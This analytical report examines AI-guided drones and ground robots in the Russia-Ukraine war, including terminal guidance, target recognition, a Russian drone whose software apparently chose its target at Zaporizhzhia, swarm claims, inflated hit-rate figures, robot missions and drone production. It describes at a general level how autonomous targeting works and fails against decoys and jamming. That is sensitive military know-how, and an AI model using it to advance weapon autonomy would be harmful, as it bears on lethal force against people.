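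Interceptor drones have the same function. A person selects the incoming drone and authorises the attack, and the software steers the interceptor into it, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*. This matters most in large raids, when pilots don't have time to steer every interceptor by hand. According to JL (2026), *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*, which summarises a New York Times report from June, interceptors have destroyed dozens of Russian drones this way.

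Russia also uses terminal guidance routinely. Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that examines captured weapons, has found AI components in downed Russian drones. The early versions did not always work. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) reported faults in the target lock of Russia's Lancet and noted that both armies had turned to fibre-optic drones instead.

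### Target recognition

Terminal guidance only has to follow a patch of pixels, while recognition software also has to find an object in the video and identify its type. According to Bondar, the distance at which drones could recognise objects had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in ideal conditions. A module by the Ukrainian company ZIR sorts objects into classes such as infantry, civilian cars, trucks, artillery and tanks.

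Most crews use recognition software to help them spot targets. A Ukrainian soldier told Radio Svoboda in October 2026 that the software can detect a target from a kilometre away and frame it with a square before the pilot notices it. The drone maker TAF Industries describes the same use in UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* and says its drone attacks only after the operator confirms. Two Ukrainian brigades tested that drone in combat, but the claim that the tests succeeded comes from the company.

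Recognition software also runs on computers behind the front. In 2022 a volunteer team called Avengers, later part of the defence ministry, trained software on road camera footage to follow Russian columns. The cameras and software lost most of their usefulness when the Russians withdrew from the north and stopped driving freely. The team had to start again with drone video, in which objects look smaller and appear from other angles. It found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model.

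The acoustic network Zvook identifies aircraft and drones by sound, with a false alarm rate of 1.6 per cent. Its developers need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone to train the system to recognise it. Designers of recognition software, like designers of radios, must therefore keep adapting to enemy changes, and an enemy who changes the look or sound of a weapon gains at least a few days before the software can recognise it.

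### Target selection without a person

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian fixed-wing drone flew into Zaporizhzhia with about five others. None of them transmitted radio signals. The drone was heading for a petrol station 14 km from the front, but it crashed into a block of flats, close to where several people had taken cover. The blast fatally wounded three of them: Oleksiy Svirin, Roman Karpiy and a student aged 19, Tetiana Bubynets. A New York Times investigation published on 24 August concluded that the drone's software had chosen what to attack.

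The evidence is unusually good for a claim of this kind. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Two contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that students use for robotics and that costs $249 or more. The contents were not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the code that specified which objects the drone should attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. However, everyone who read the code worked for Ukraine, and they consider it only the most likely explanation that the drone was looking for propane tanks.

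Bondar told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of the investigation, went further and called the drone itself "fully autonomous". But operators had chosen the petrol station and the time of launch. Once the drone arrived, its software chose what to hit, and no person could approve the choice or stop the attack.

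The drone also missed. The Insider reports that it failed to get around a building near the petrol station. The three people apparently died because of this flying error, not because the software mistook them for a target, so better target recognition would not have saved them.

Ukraine has tried something similar. According to Censor.NET, Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, told The Times that Ukraine had spent recent months testing a fully autonomous AI system in occupied Crimea, and that it had attacked fuel stores and military vehicles without killing any civilians. Fedorov was describing his own side's weapon, and nobody has published wreckage or code that would confirm his account. The Ukrainian company X-Drone had told Chivers in 2025 that it had trained drones to find and hit stationary objects such as oil tanks without a pilot.

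Ukrainian intelligence has found Jetson computers in Russia's V2U drone, a version of the Shahed, and the S-71M cruise missile. The computers alone are weak evidence that these weapons select targets, because the same hardware can run navigation or terminal guidance, and only the software shows which function a weapon performed.

### Coordination among several drones

Bondar defines a true swarm as a group of drones that communicate, make decisions and adjust to one another. In 2025 she found only small experiments. Max Makarchuk, who leads AI work at the Ukrainian state body Brave1, was already planning for a front with no connection between pilots and drones, but Euromaidan Press judged that swarm technology was not ready.

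The strongest case is software from the company Swarmer. The Wall Street Journal interviewed a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used it more than 100 times. The operator sets the target, and the drones decide among themselves which attacks first and when. The drones do coordinate in combat, but in small groups. *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields* (Kirichenko, 2024) reports that Swarmer's chief executive, Serhiy Kupriienko, has claimed the technology can manage hundreds of drones, but he was describing what AI makes possible, not how many drones it has managed at the front.

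Other products reduce pilots' workload without letting drones decide anything together. Ukrainian developers have linked several drones in one app, so that a pilot can hand a drone to another pilot or line up attacks in quick sequence. Pasika, from the firm Sine Engineering, lets one operator manage dozens of drones. Another start-up, Strategy Force Solutions, said in May 2025 that its "mothership" had carried AI-guided attack drones on combat missions, a claim that *Ukraine Reportedly Deploys AI Drone Motherships in First Autonomous Combat Strikes* (Litnarovych and Frolova) attributes to the company itself.

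Many drones in the air at once can look like a swarm from the ground. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that long-range raids sometimes used up to 20 drones, some of which distracted air defences while others flew to the target. Planners can assign those roles before launch. The six drones over Zaporizhzhia sent no radio signals, so they could not have coordinated by radio.

Even under jamming, drones flying close together in a swarm could keep in touch using much weaker radios than a pilot needs, because a transmitter 100 metres away delivers 10,000 times as much power as an equal one 10 km away. Russia has used mesh networks, in which drones relay one another's signals, since 2025. But transmitting makes a group easier to detect, and making decisions together in a changing fight is harder than relaying signals.

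### Where the 80 per cent figure came from

Kirichenko (2025) wrote in *War Room*, the US Army War College's online journal, that AI had already raised the accuracy of Ukraine's FPV drones from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. The article gives no count of launches or hits.

The numbers go back to July 2024, when a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 per cent. The official predicted that AI could raise the rate to around 80 per cent, according to the report as carried by The Christian Science Monitor. In December 2024 Kirichenko attributed the same figures to Makarchuk and correctly presented the 80 per cent as a projection, but ten months later he presented it as a result.

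Bondar's study contains a similar claim from other people, interviewees at several military organisations and companies. They agreed that autonomous navigation, by which she mainly means terminal guidance, raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80. Agreement among people in one industry is weak support, because they may all have heard the same number. Her baseline also makes the gain look larger. Elsewhere in the study, operators say that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without the software. Compared with those pilots, a 75 per cent success rate would be an improvement of 1.5 to 2.5 times, not the three to four times she reports.

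The founder of The Fourth Law, whose TFL-1 module can lock onto a target, told UNITED24 Media that the module made strikes two to four times as effective. The company has since claimed two to five times. A fivefold gain in hit rate is possible only if ordinary drones hit no more than 20 per cent of the time. Jajcay's team hit on 43 per cent of sorties, so its rate could not rise fivefold.

DroneXL (2026), citing Chivers's investigation, gives a hit rate above 70 per cent for Schmidt's drones. The investigation's figure of 1,000 Bumblebee combat flights came from a manufacturer's pamphlet. Technicians who worked with AI-enhanced weapons at the front told Chivers that these tended to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. The technicians had less reason than a manufacturer to exaggerate the weapons' performance.

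### Running the chain again

The illustrative chain from the interviews with drone units gave 27 hits per 100 drones. Terminal guidance should improve two of its four steps, the link and the strike. If each of them succeeds 90 per cent of the time and nothing else changes, the result is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.52,

or about 1.9 drones per hit instead of 3.7. Even with a perfect link and a perfect strike, the rate could not exceed 64 per cent, because a fifth of the drones never take off and a fifth of the warheads never explode.

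The claims may still be honest. They may simply count something else.

| What is counted | Ordinary drone | With terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions on target per drone delivered | 27% | 52% |
| Explosions on target per drone that takes off | 34% | 65% |
| Strikes on target, exploded or not, per drone that takes off | 42% | 81% |

The last row is very close to the claimed rise from 30–50 per cent to around 80. For the same weapon, a pilot could report that 81 per cent of drones reached their target, while an army working out how many it must buy to destroy that target could use a figure of 52 per cent.

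The two values of 0.9 are assumptions, and the value for the link depends on the jammer. Many Russian vehicles and positions carry small jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres, and a drone that locks on from a kilometre away easily passes through their jamming. In the earlier example, which involved a powerful jammer, the pilot lost control 3.2 km from it. Drones recognise targets in combat at about 1 km on average, which leaves more than 2 km in which the drone has neither a pilot nor a target. Some modules cover the gap by holding height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area, but this helps little if the target is in the middle of it.

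The best public test of the strike step is the ministry's from September 2026. Seven manufacturers each had up to three attempts to fly a drone 2 km, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six hit it at least twice and passed. A drone with a 70 per cent chance of hitting on each attempt has a 78 per cent chance of hitting at least twice in three, so if all seven manufacturers had such drones, five or six would be expected to pass. The result is therefore compatible with a strike rate well below 90 per cent. The ministry mentions no jamming, decoys or enemy fire in its description.

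A hit rate of 52 per cent, rather than 80, would still be a large improvement. If a 350-dollar drone carried a 150-dollar module, the lowest price The Fourth Law now quotes, each hit would cost about 970 dollars instead of 1,300. At these prices, the module pays for itself once it raises the hit rate by 43 per cent relative to the rate without it.

David Axe argues in *Autonomous attack drones are pummeling Russian supply lines* (Trench Art, 2026) that a shift in technology has largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay. That may be true of the Hornet, the weapon Axe writes about, but better guidance does not fix the other failures Jajcay counted.

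### What still fails

Bondar's study is inconsistent about decoys. Her summary says AI counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but her chapter on recognition calls them one of the most pressing challenges and says inflatable tanks and false guns confuse algorithms as well as people. The chapter is more believable, because developers have to keep retraining their software on new footage as the enemy changes its disguises. Ukrainian engineers told her they retrain it often.

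Even a small error rate can also produce mostly false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose software spots 90 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. If a drone searches an area with 200 other vehicles for every tank, it will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 2 false ones per tank, so fewer than a third of its alarms will be right. A person who checks each alarm can reject most of the false ones. Without that person, the drone has to be limited to places where nearly everything is a legitimate target, which helps to explain why fuel stores in occupied territory made an attractive first test.

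Recognising a type of object does not establish who owns it. Bohdanov, the Ukrainian commander whom Reuters met, has a T-72, and the platoon that Watling watched fights in captured Russian tanks. A drone programmed to attack any Russian model of tank would attack both. Similarly, recognising a minivan does not establish whether it is carrying soldiers or a family. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert warned that a drone sent 200 km on its own could develop an error and end up threatening civilians or its own side.

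The computers are cheap because most of the drones carrying them will not come back. Video arrives at 30 or more frames a second, so a small processor can run only a small model that recognizes a few kinds of object. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the cameras' images, and the software makes more errors in dense towns. When NORDA demonstrated its module to Chivers, the drone repeatedly caught up with a car whose driver tried to evade it, but this was in daylight over open fields, with no other traffic, branches or power lines in the way.

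Software also fails when its users are poorly trained. The head of the Ukrainian firm Twist Robotics told Kirichenko that build-it-yourself drone kits that came with poor training flooded the front in 2024 and quickly failed.

### What people still decide

Ordinarily, a person looks at the video, decides the object is a legitimate target and marks it. The Ukrainian ministry says a human still decides on every strike, and the pilots Kirichenko interviewed wanted to keep it that way. One of them, Danylo, thought AI should help with aiming only after a human had identified the threat.

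That decision becomes final earlier than it does with an ordinary drone. Underdog can steer a drone over 2,000 metres, which takes two minutes at 60 km an hour. If jamming cuts the link during that time, the pilot can't call off the attack, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. Lipa was in this position over Borysivka, though nobody reported that anything went wrong.

At Zaporizhzhia, people made their last decision before launch. They had chosen the petrol station, loaded the terrain images and trained the software on a category of object. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. Fedorov's statement about Crimea implies that Ukraine has also tested such weapons. His statement is consistent with the ministry's promise only if deciding to launch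 counts as deciding to strike.

Some of the most automated flights take more human preparation than less automated ones. The Lyutyi, the long-range drone that Ukraine sends against Russian oil refineries, flies much of its route by itself, but analysts and intelligence officers prepare each mission in detail. An operator told Bondar that he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission, with the target, the air defences along the way and a minute-by-minute schedule. The route usually has more than 1,000 waypoints. In 2025 a person still steered most final approaches.

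The 128 states that belong to the UN convention on inhumane weapons planned to meet in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss whether to negotiate binding rules for weapons that choose their own targets. A treaty that allowed terminal guidance but banned target selection would be hard to enforce, because both can run on the same drone with the same camera and computer. Investigators could tell what the Zaporizhzhia drone had done only because its software was unencrypted. Ukrainian manufacturers encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it.

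## Ground robots and reports of fights without infantry

An aerial drone cannot occupy a trench, so an army without infantry would need ground robots that can. Ukrainian officers have announced several fights as the first without infantry, and in each of them people steered the robots from a distance. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026), a study by a policy researcher in Kyiv, reports an estimate by the head of the robot maker Ark Robotics that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. In these announcements, "without infantry" means that no soldiers went forward with the machines, though operators, drone pilots and mechanics still worked behind them.

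### The reported firsts

In December 2024 Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade, known as Khartiia, attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) describes dozens of ground robots and FPV drones working together. The robots watched the enemy, cleared mines and fired machine guns. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* cites a Wall Street Journal account that mentions 50 aerial drones. Bidochko calls this Ukraine's first fully robotised operation, which is a fair description of the assault, but infantry took the ground afterwards. Russia had already used tracked robots with grenade launchers to support assault troops near Avdiivka in March 2024, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus.

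In April 2026, President Zelensky announced that robots and drones alone had taken a Russian position for the first time in the war. The Independent's *Ukraine’s land robots are revolutionising the shapeshifting war with Russia* (2026) says the unit was the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade and quotes Zelensky as saying that the Russians surrendered and that no infantry took part. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the brigade's robot unit, described what was probably the same action in The Public's *The robot revolution*. One robot blew up the entrance to the fortification. When a second approached, the soldiers inside raised a white flag, and Ukrainian troops entered and took the position without firing a shot. The two accounts are compatible if Zelensky was referring only to the fighting and not to the troops' occupation of the position afterward. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position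 in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, called the event a milestone but warned against overstating its importance, because robots would have their greatest effect in supporting roles for the foreseeable future.

The same brigade had announced in July 2025 that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its drones and robots, and the details closely match Zinkevych's story. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the surrender of three Russians to a ground robot near Lyman in January 2026 as probably the first on record. If the brigade's announcement is accurate, the Kharkiv surrender came earlier.

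Few Russians seem to have surrendered to ground robots. The deputy commander of NC13, the Third Army Corps's unit for armed robots, told Reuters of at least two prisoners (*Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). Fedorov's figure of more than 100 Russians who surrendered over the winter covers unmanned systems of every kind. Defenders may also choose to stay silent in a cellar rather than surrender.

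In the best-known case of a robot holding ground, from late 2025, the Third Army Corps said that a single remotely steered robot with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days. Zinkevych said in Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* that only the robot was at the position. But crews serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours. Either the robot drove back for this and left the position empty, or mechanics went forward and people were there too. "Held" probably means that the gun covered the ground in front of it. That is still useful where soldiers are scarce, and *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in some sectors at most 12 soldiers defend 5 to 10 kilometres. The claim comes from the corps itself, though, and how hard the task was depends on how often Russians attacked that spot.

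The largest reported robot assault took place near Lyman, apparently on 28 October 2026. The first accounts were Russian. According to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), a pro-Russian channel counted 28 Ukrainian robots, 18 with anti-tank grenade launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight with explosive charges. The channel claimed that Russian drones had stopped the attack. By 6 November the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the action, and nobody had established whether infantry took part.

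Ukrainian commentators made stronger claims. The broadcaster 24 Kanal said that no infantry had joined the assault, and called this technological precedent the main victory. A commentator for NV wrote that the footage did not show all 28 robots destroyed. He added that the attack had drawn in Russian troops from neighbouring positions, which let Ukrainian units push Russian forces back on one flank. If he is right, the attack worked as a diversion, and other units took the ground.

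The division of work between people and machines varied among smaller actions in 2026. The account of the village fight comes from Jauns.lv's *Kājnieku vietā kaujā dodas roboti* (2026), a Latvian report based on the brigade's statement.

| Date | Unit and place | What the machines did | What people did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 100th Mechanized Brigade | Of three robots, one drew attention and another took 300 kg of explosives to a Russian shelter | Operated the robots | 24 Kanal |
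| About 1 June | 115th Mechanized Brigade, Novoplatonivka | One armed robot gave covering fire | Searched and cleared the village | Jauns.lv |
| July | 123rd Brigade, Kinburn Spit | An unmanned boat landed a robot with a machine gun, which attacked targets ashore | Operated both; no soldier landed | Bidochko |
| September | 3rd Assault Brigade, Operation Vivaldi | Robots fired grenade launchers at Russian positions, then blew up inside them | Operated the robots and used electronic warfare against Russian drones | Defence24 |

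NC13 has also used heavy drones to carry robots 15 to 20 kilometres behind Russian lines, where the robots attack dugouts and supply routes, according to Lisunova (2026) in *Washington should pay attention to Ukraine's new robotic counteroffensive*. Lisunova, who is arguing for American support, reports more than 100 successful operations since January 2026. Such drones can lift 40 kilograms at most, by the highest estimate, so only small robots can travel this way. They can raid a position but can't carry much to help them hold it.

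None of these accounts describes machines taking and holding a position without soldiers following. The robot that stayed for 45 days was defending, and the one on the Kinburn Spit was on a raid.

### What most robots do

Ukraine's defence ministry publishes a monthly count of ground-robot missions. Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026) lists these counts up to October.

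| Month in 2026 | Supply and evacuation missions | Change on the previous month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | |
| February | 7,960 | +6% |
| March | 9,072 | +14% |
| April | 11,028 | +22% |
| May | 14,059 | +27% |
| June | 16,663 | +19% |
| July | 19,935 | +20% |
| August | 25,136 | +26% |
| September | 28,491 | +13% |
| October | 31,398 | +10% |

The missions over the ten months total about 171,000, and October's count is 4.2 times January's. At first the growth came from more units using ground robots. Bidochko reports that the number of units with them rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. That is 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May, so the average unit was not using its robots more often.

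The ministry seems to correct its records. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, in September it gave 25,143 missions for August, seven more than in the later series. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) explains that units log each successful mission, so the count omits robots that never arrived. A success rate therefore can't be calculated from this count or from the official count of drone strikes.

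Jauns.lv calls the same totals "combat missions", but the ministry's figures cover supply and evacuation. The clearest breakdown comes from the 3rd Assault Brigade, where about 95 per cent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. At that rate, robots across the whole army would have carried out about 660 combat tasks in October. The real number is probably lower, because this brigade includes NC13 and has more experience of fighting with robots than most brigades. UNITED24 Media puts assault missions only in the "dozens". Combat tasks also include jobs short of an assault, such as when an NC13 robot pulled a trailer of three bombs onto a bridge on a Russian supply route.

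A typical load is 200 to 300 kilograms, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026), a summary of ministry figures. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tonnes in January 2025 and 300 tonnes a year later. At 250 kilograms a trip, 300 tonnes would be 1,200 trips, or about 40 a day, a sixth of all the missions the ministry counted that month. A soldier can carry about 20 kilograms to the front, so moving 300 tonnes on foot would have taken 15,000 trips through the kill zone.

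The 3rd Assault Brigade says that robots now carry all of its wounded and dead from the battlefield, while UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) puts robots' share at no more than 0.3 per cent of all medical evacuations. That total may include every later transfer by ambulance, in which case robots could still have a high share of evacuations over the few kilometres nearest the front. The article also attributes the whole army's mission totals to the National Guard, so its numbers deserve some caution.

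### Losses and costs

Bidochko's study allows rough estimates of the overall loss rate and the cost per mission, though it gives neither figure. The head of the Ukrainian manufacturer TENCORE said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day. If that brigade ran 40 missions a day, as the 3rd Assault Brigade apparently did that winter, it would have lost a robot on 5 to 12.5 per cent of missions, and each robot would have lasted 8 to 20 missions on average. At 15,000 to 20,000 dollars per robot, each mission would have cost 750 to 2,500 dollars in lost robots, or 3 to 10 dollars per kilogram delivered.

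A brigade with fewer missions and the same losses would have a much higher loss rate, and the price is uncertain. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the crew, repairs and satellite link. The army's purchasing suggests that it expects heavy losses. It ordered more than 22,000 robots in roughly the first half of 2026, when its robots completed 66,300 missions. That is about one new robot for every three missions, although some of the new robots were meant to enlarge the fleet.

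The odds can be far worse in some conditions, where robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five, according to a Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute. In autumn 2025 a badly wounded soldier lay trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Bidochko (2026), in *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War*, recounts that Ukrainian crews sent seven robots for him. Mines, drones and gunfire destroyed six, and the seventh, though damaged, brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre journey. If each robot had a one-in-five chance, seven attempts would have a 79 per cent chance of at least one success, so losing six robots before one succeeded was not unusually unlucky. The six lost robots cost perhaps 90,000 to 120,000 dollars. Rescue teams on foot would have faced the same mines and drones.

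A 2024 Ukrainian General Staff model estimated that systematic use of robots could cut casualties by up to 30 per cent in the units they support, as Bidochko makes clear. Many writers present this forecast as a result. *Networked for War*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, says the General Staff "reports" that robots have reduced casualties by that much. Writers have treated the 80 per cent hit rate for AI-guided drones the same way.

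### Why robots struggle

Ground is much harder to cross than air. Shell craters, clay, undergrowth and rubble stop machines that did well on a test range, and a robot built for a ruined town may get stuck in a wood. Units therefore modify their robots near the front. The head of a Ukrainian support foundation told the Lowy Institute that trenches would also need to be wider, smoother and better covered from above so that robots could use them.

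Robots are also slow, which gives Russian drones more time to find them. Their typical top speed is about 15 kilometres an hour, but they rarely keep it up. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a Bizon robot took 12 hours to drive 12 kilometres out and 12 back to fetch a casualty, an average of 2 kilometres an hour, or less than half of walking pace. An FPV drone hit the robot on the way and it briefly lost its link, but the wounded soldier survived. In another unit, one Termit robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, nearly five hours per trip.

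Crews often drive ground robots at night to avoid drones, according to the Lowy Institute's *Drone wall, robot shield*. Armour helps little because it adds weight and heat, and the heat makes the robot easier to see with a thermal camera. Ukraine has mostly chosen light robots and accepted the losses.

Supply routes through the kill zone have lengthened faster than the robots' radio range. Many early robots had a control range of 2 to 5 kilometres, while the routes now run for 15 to 20 kilometres or more. Terrain and plants block the signal to a robot's low antenna, so crews switch between radio, cable, Starlink and airborne relays. Since mid-2026 Russia has jammed the satellite frequencies that Starlink terminals use. Even without jamming, the terminals often can't send enough data for the continuous video that an armed robot needs. When the video fails, a robot may stop in a crater or on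 an open road, where it is an easy target.

Software that drives the robot when the link breaks would help most. In November 2026 soldiers from the Khartiia corps reported that a robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission without operator input. They had first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model, and cameras helped the robot avoid obstacles. UA.News called it a world first, and a similar test by the Achilles brigade was called the same weeks later. The method suits a supply road that crews use every day. It would suit an assault much less well, because nobody can scan the ground inside the enemy's position beforehand, and shelling changes it. Bidochko concludes that robots do best on repeated missions along known routes. Zinkevych raised a further problem for armed robots with RBC-Ukraine (2026), asking how anyone could be sure that a machine would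 tell a friend from an enemy.

Until such software works reliably, robots will require a lot of labour. A team of soldiers typically supervises and supports each mission, and each additional robot generally needs another operator. The Third Army Corps keeps workshops near the front where mechanics repair and refit the robots. These soldiers and mechanics are safer than a driver or a stretcher team in the kill zone, but the army still has to find and train them.

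### A third of the infantry

Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, wants robots to replace a third of its front-line infantry by the end of 2026. He set the target in the spring, according to the Ukrainian news site Novyny.LIVE, and said robots might eventually replace up to half but ruled out full replacement. The Lowy Institute gives a much higher long-run figure of up to 80 per cent. In June Biletskyi's deputy, Maksym Zhorin, spoke of 30 per cent by autumn (24 Канал's *НРК до осені мають замінити 30% людей на фронті* (2026)). When Reuters visited in September, the corps was again aiming for the end of the year.

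Progress towards the target is hard to judge, partly because many infantry posts are already empty. Livingstone reports that front-line units often have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised soldiers, and some have 30 per cent. The brigades in Biletskyi's corps are also below full strength. A robot that fills an empty post doesn't replace a soldier, though it may keep the position from collapsing. A commander could also reach the target by leaving more ground to drones and mines.

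Biletskyi also told Reuters that infantry now does only 10 per cent of the tasks it did before drones became widespread. He gave no source, so the figure is best read as a commander's impression. It is plausible for carrying supplies, scouting and shooting at a distance, which drones and robots have largely taken over in his corps. But some tasks are harder to replace than others, which a simple count doesn't reflect. Reuters judged that robots struggle with physical obstacles, cannot clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can, and are not yet numerous enough to attack in swarms. Mint, an Indian newspaper, took the report to mean that human troops would remain essential for many tasks.

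The two views are closer than they seem, since Biletskyi doesn't expect to do without infantry either. Operation Vivaldi, his corps's offensive, is the best test so far. At the start, robots cleared mines from 30 kilometres of road in two nights, according to NV. During some stages they carried 80 per cent of the supplies and 90 per cent of the casualties, according to Zinkevych, as reported by Lisunova. Ryan thinks the operation began a new kind of land combat, but he still describes robots supporting the infantry in the attack.

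## Production and staffing figures

Robots that replace soldiers at the front still need people to build, move, steer and repair them, as do the aerial drones that cause most of the casualties. Neither army publishes a count of these people. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) reports the results that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces released for autumn 2026, which allow a rough estimate of how many soldiers that branch needs for each strike.

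### From parts to strike

An FPV drone is a frame with four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a circuit board that keeps it level. Factory workers, many of them in China, make the parts. Assemblers in Ukraine and Russia solder the parts together, load the software and test the drones, while engineers rewrite the software as jamming changes. Drivers take the finished drones towards the front, and ground robots now carry them for some of the last kilometres.

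Someone near the launch point has to check each drone and fit its warhead. About a quarter of the drones in Jajcay's team had a fault that kept them on the ground. Ukraine's defence ministry has approved a mobile drone repair workshop called Nebokray, according to UA.News' *In 2026, DOT contracted for 300% more drones than last year* (2026).

A second crew flying a reconnaissance drone often finds the pilot's target and marks it on a map in Delta, and nearby units can respond without a long chain of approvals. Brovdi, the commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces, estimates that he leaves about 90 per cent of combat decisions to his soldiers, according to a Wall Street Journal interview summarised by UNIAN. During the flight, a navigator may sit beside the pilot and follow the map, as Lipa's did over Borysivka, and another crew may fly a relay drone or film the result.

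After a strike, reviewers check the video before the unit gets its points, and analysts use the recordings to compare drones and warheads. One unit, Madyar's Birds, collects 10 to 12 terabytes of data a day. If all of it were video at 2 gigabytes an hour, that would be at least 5,000 hours, and more than 600 people would need a full working day to watch it.

Ukraine's army once had no formal specialism for drone operators. It now has separate ones for flying and supporting particular types of drone, according to Molloy. Learning to fly a drone by hand takes many hours of flying, but Bondar found in her CSIS study that soldiers could learn to operate one with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. That is enough time to learn the controls, but a crew must also know how to hide, handle explosives and tell a decoy from a real gun.

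### How many drones

In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones. By 2025, according to Molloy, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, a 900-fold increase. The number of companies grew about 70-fold, while the average company's output grew about 13-fold, from some 700 drones a year to 9,000. The comparison is loose because the 2022 figure covers drones of all kinds and the 2025 figure may have been a target, but most of the growth still came from the rise in the number of companies.

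Molloy's figure of 10,000 drones used a month in 2024 looks a year out of date. It doesn't fit that year's output of about two million, and *Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 essay in the Texas National Security Review, cites a RUSI estimate that Ukraine was already losing 10,000 a month in 2023. Much of the increase to more than 200,000 a month must therefore have come during 2024. According to President Zelensky, Ukraine also built 100,000 long-range drones that year.

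Estimates of Ukraine's drone production in 2026 vary widely. Zelensky said in July that the country was making 10 million drones of all types a year and aimed to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expected eight to nine million FPV drones alone (UA.News, 2026, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*). Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council put the industry's capacity at more than eight million a year, while another plan for 2026 gave three million. Capacity is what factories could build with enough money and orders, and some plans may cover only expected state purchases.

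Contracts are firmer evidence than plans. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports purchases, despite its title. The ministry announced in October that its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, and that deliveries were almost 3.7 times as high, a rise of almost 270 per cent rather than 370. UA.News attributes the increase in deliveries to FPV drones alone. It also reports that FPV contracts already exceeded the total for all of 2025 by 54 per cent, and contracts for all types of drone by 300 per cent. Orders for other types must therefore have grown much faster, which fits Ukraine's expansion of mid-range strikes in 2026.

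Russian First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said that manufacturers could build more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, as many as they had built in a month in 2023, according to Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026). At that rate, they would build about 5.5 million a year. UNN reported a Russian plan for more than 7.3 million strike drones in 2026, which would require 20,000 a day.

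Vadym Skibitskyi, a deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said that Russia's annual order for long-range Shahed-type drones had risen from about 12,000 in 2024 to more than 100,000 in 2026 (LB.ua, *Росія замовила понад 100 тисяч "Шахедів" на 2026 рік*, 2026). The 2026 figure includes the Gerbera, a cheaper model that Russia often uses as a decoy, so many of these drones may carry little or no explosive.

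### Whose parts

Both armies depend on China for drone parts. China makes most of the world's supply of the strong permanent magnets in drone motors and the lithium cells in drone batteries, and it is a major source of cameras, circuit boards and optical fibre. Beijing has banned sales of key drone and microelectronic parts to Ukraine, according to Bondar's CSIS study. Ukrainian output kept growing, which suggests that many of the parts still arrived through intermediaries. They probably cost more and took longer to arrive, as fibre did.

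Ukrainian manufacturers have responded by making more of their equipment at home. Molloy gives the example of the Shmavik, a Ukrainian reconnaissance quadcopter that is replacing the Chinese Mavic. P30, a company founder she interviewed, said Ukrainian firms first bought Chinese fibre-optic cable and rewound it, and that Ukrainian production of the fibre itself grew from nothing only in 2024 and 2025. He added that drawing a glass thread 30 to 50 km long from raw materials takes a capable production line.

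Official figures can overstate domestic manufacture. Ukrainian companies made nearly 91 per cent of the 1,526 models of weapons and other equipment that the defence ministry approved in the first eight months of 2026. That percentage is based on who made the finished product, so a drone can count as Ukrainian even if its motors and battery cells came from China.

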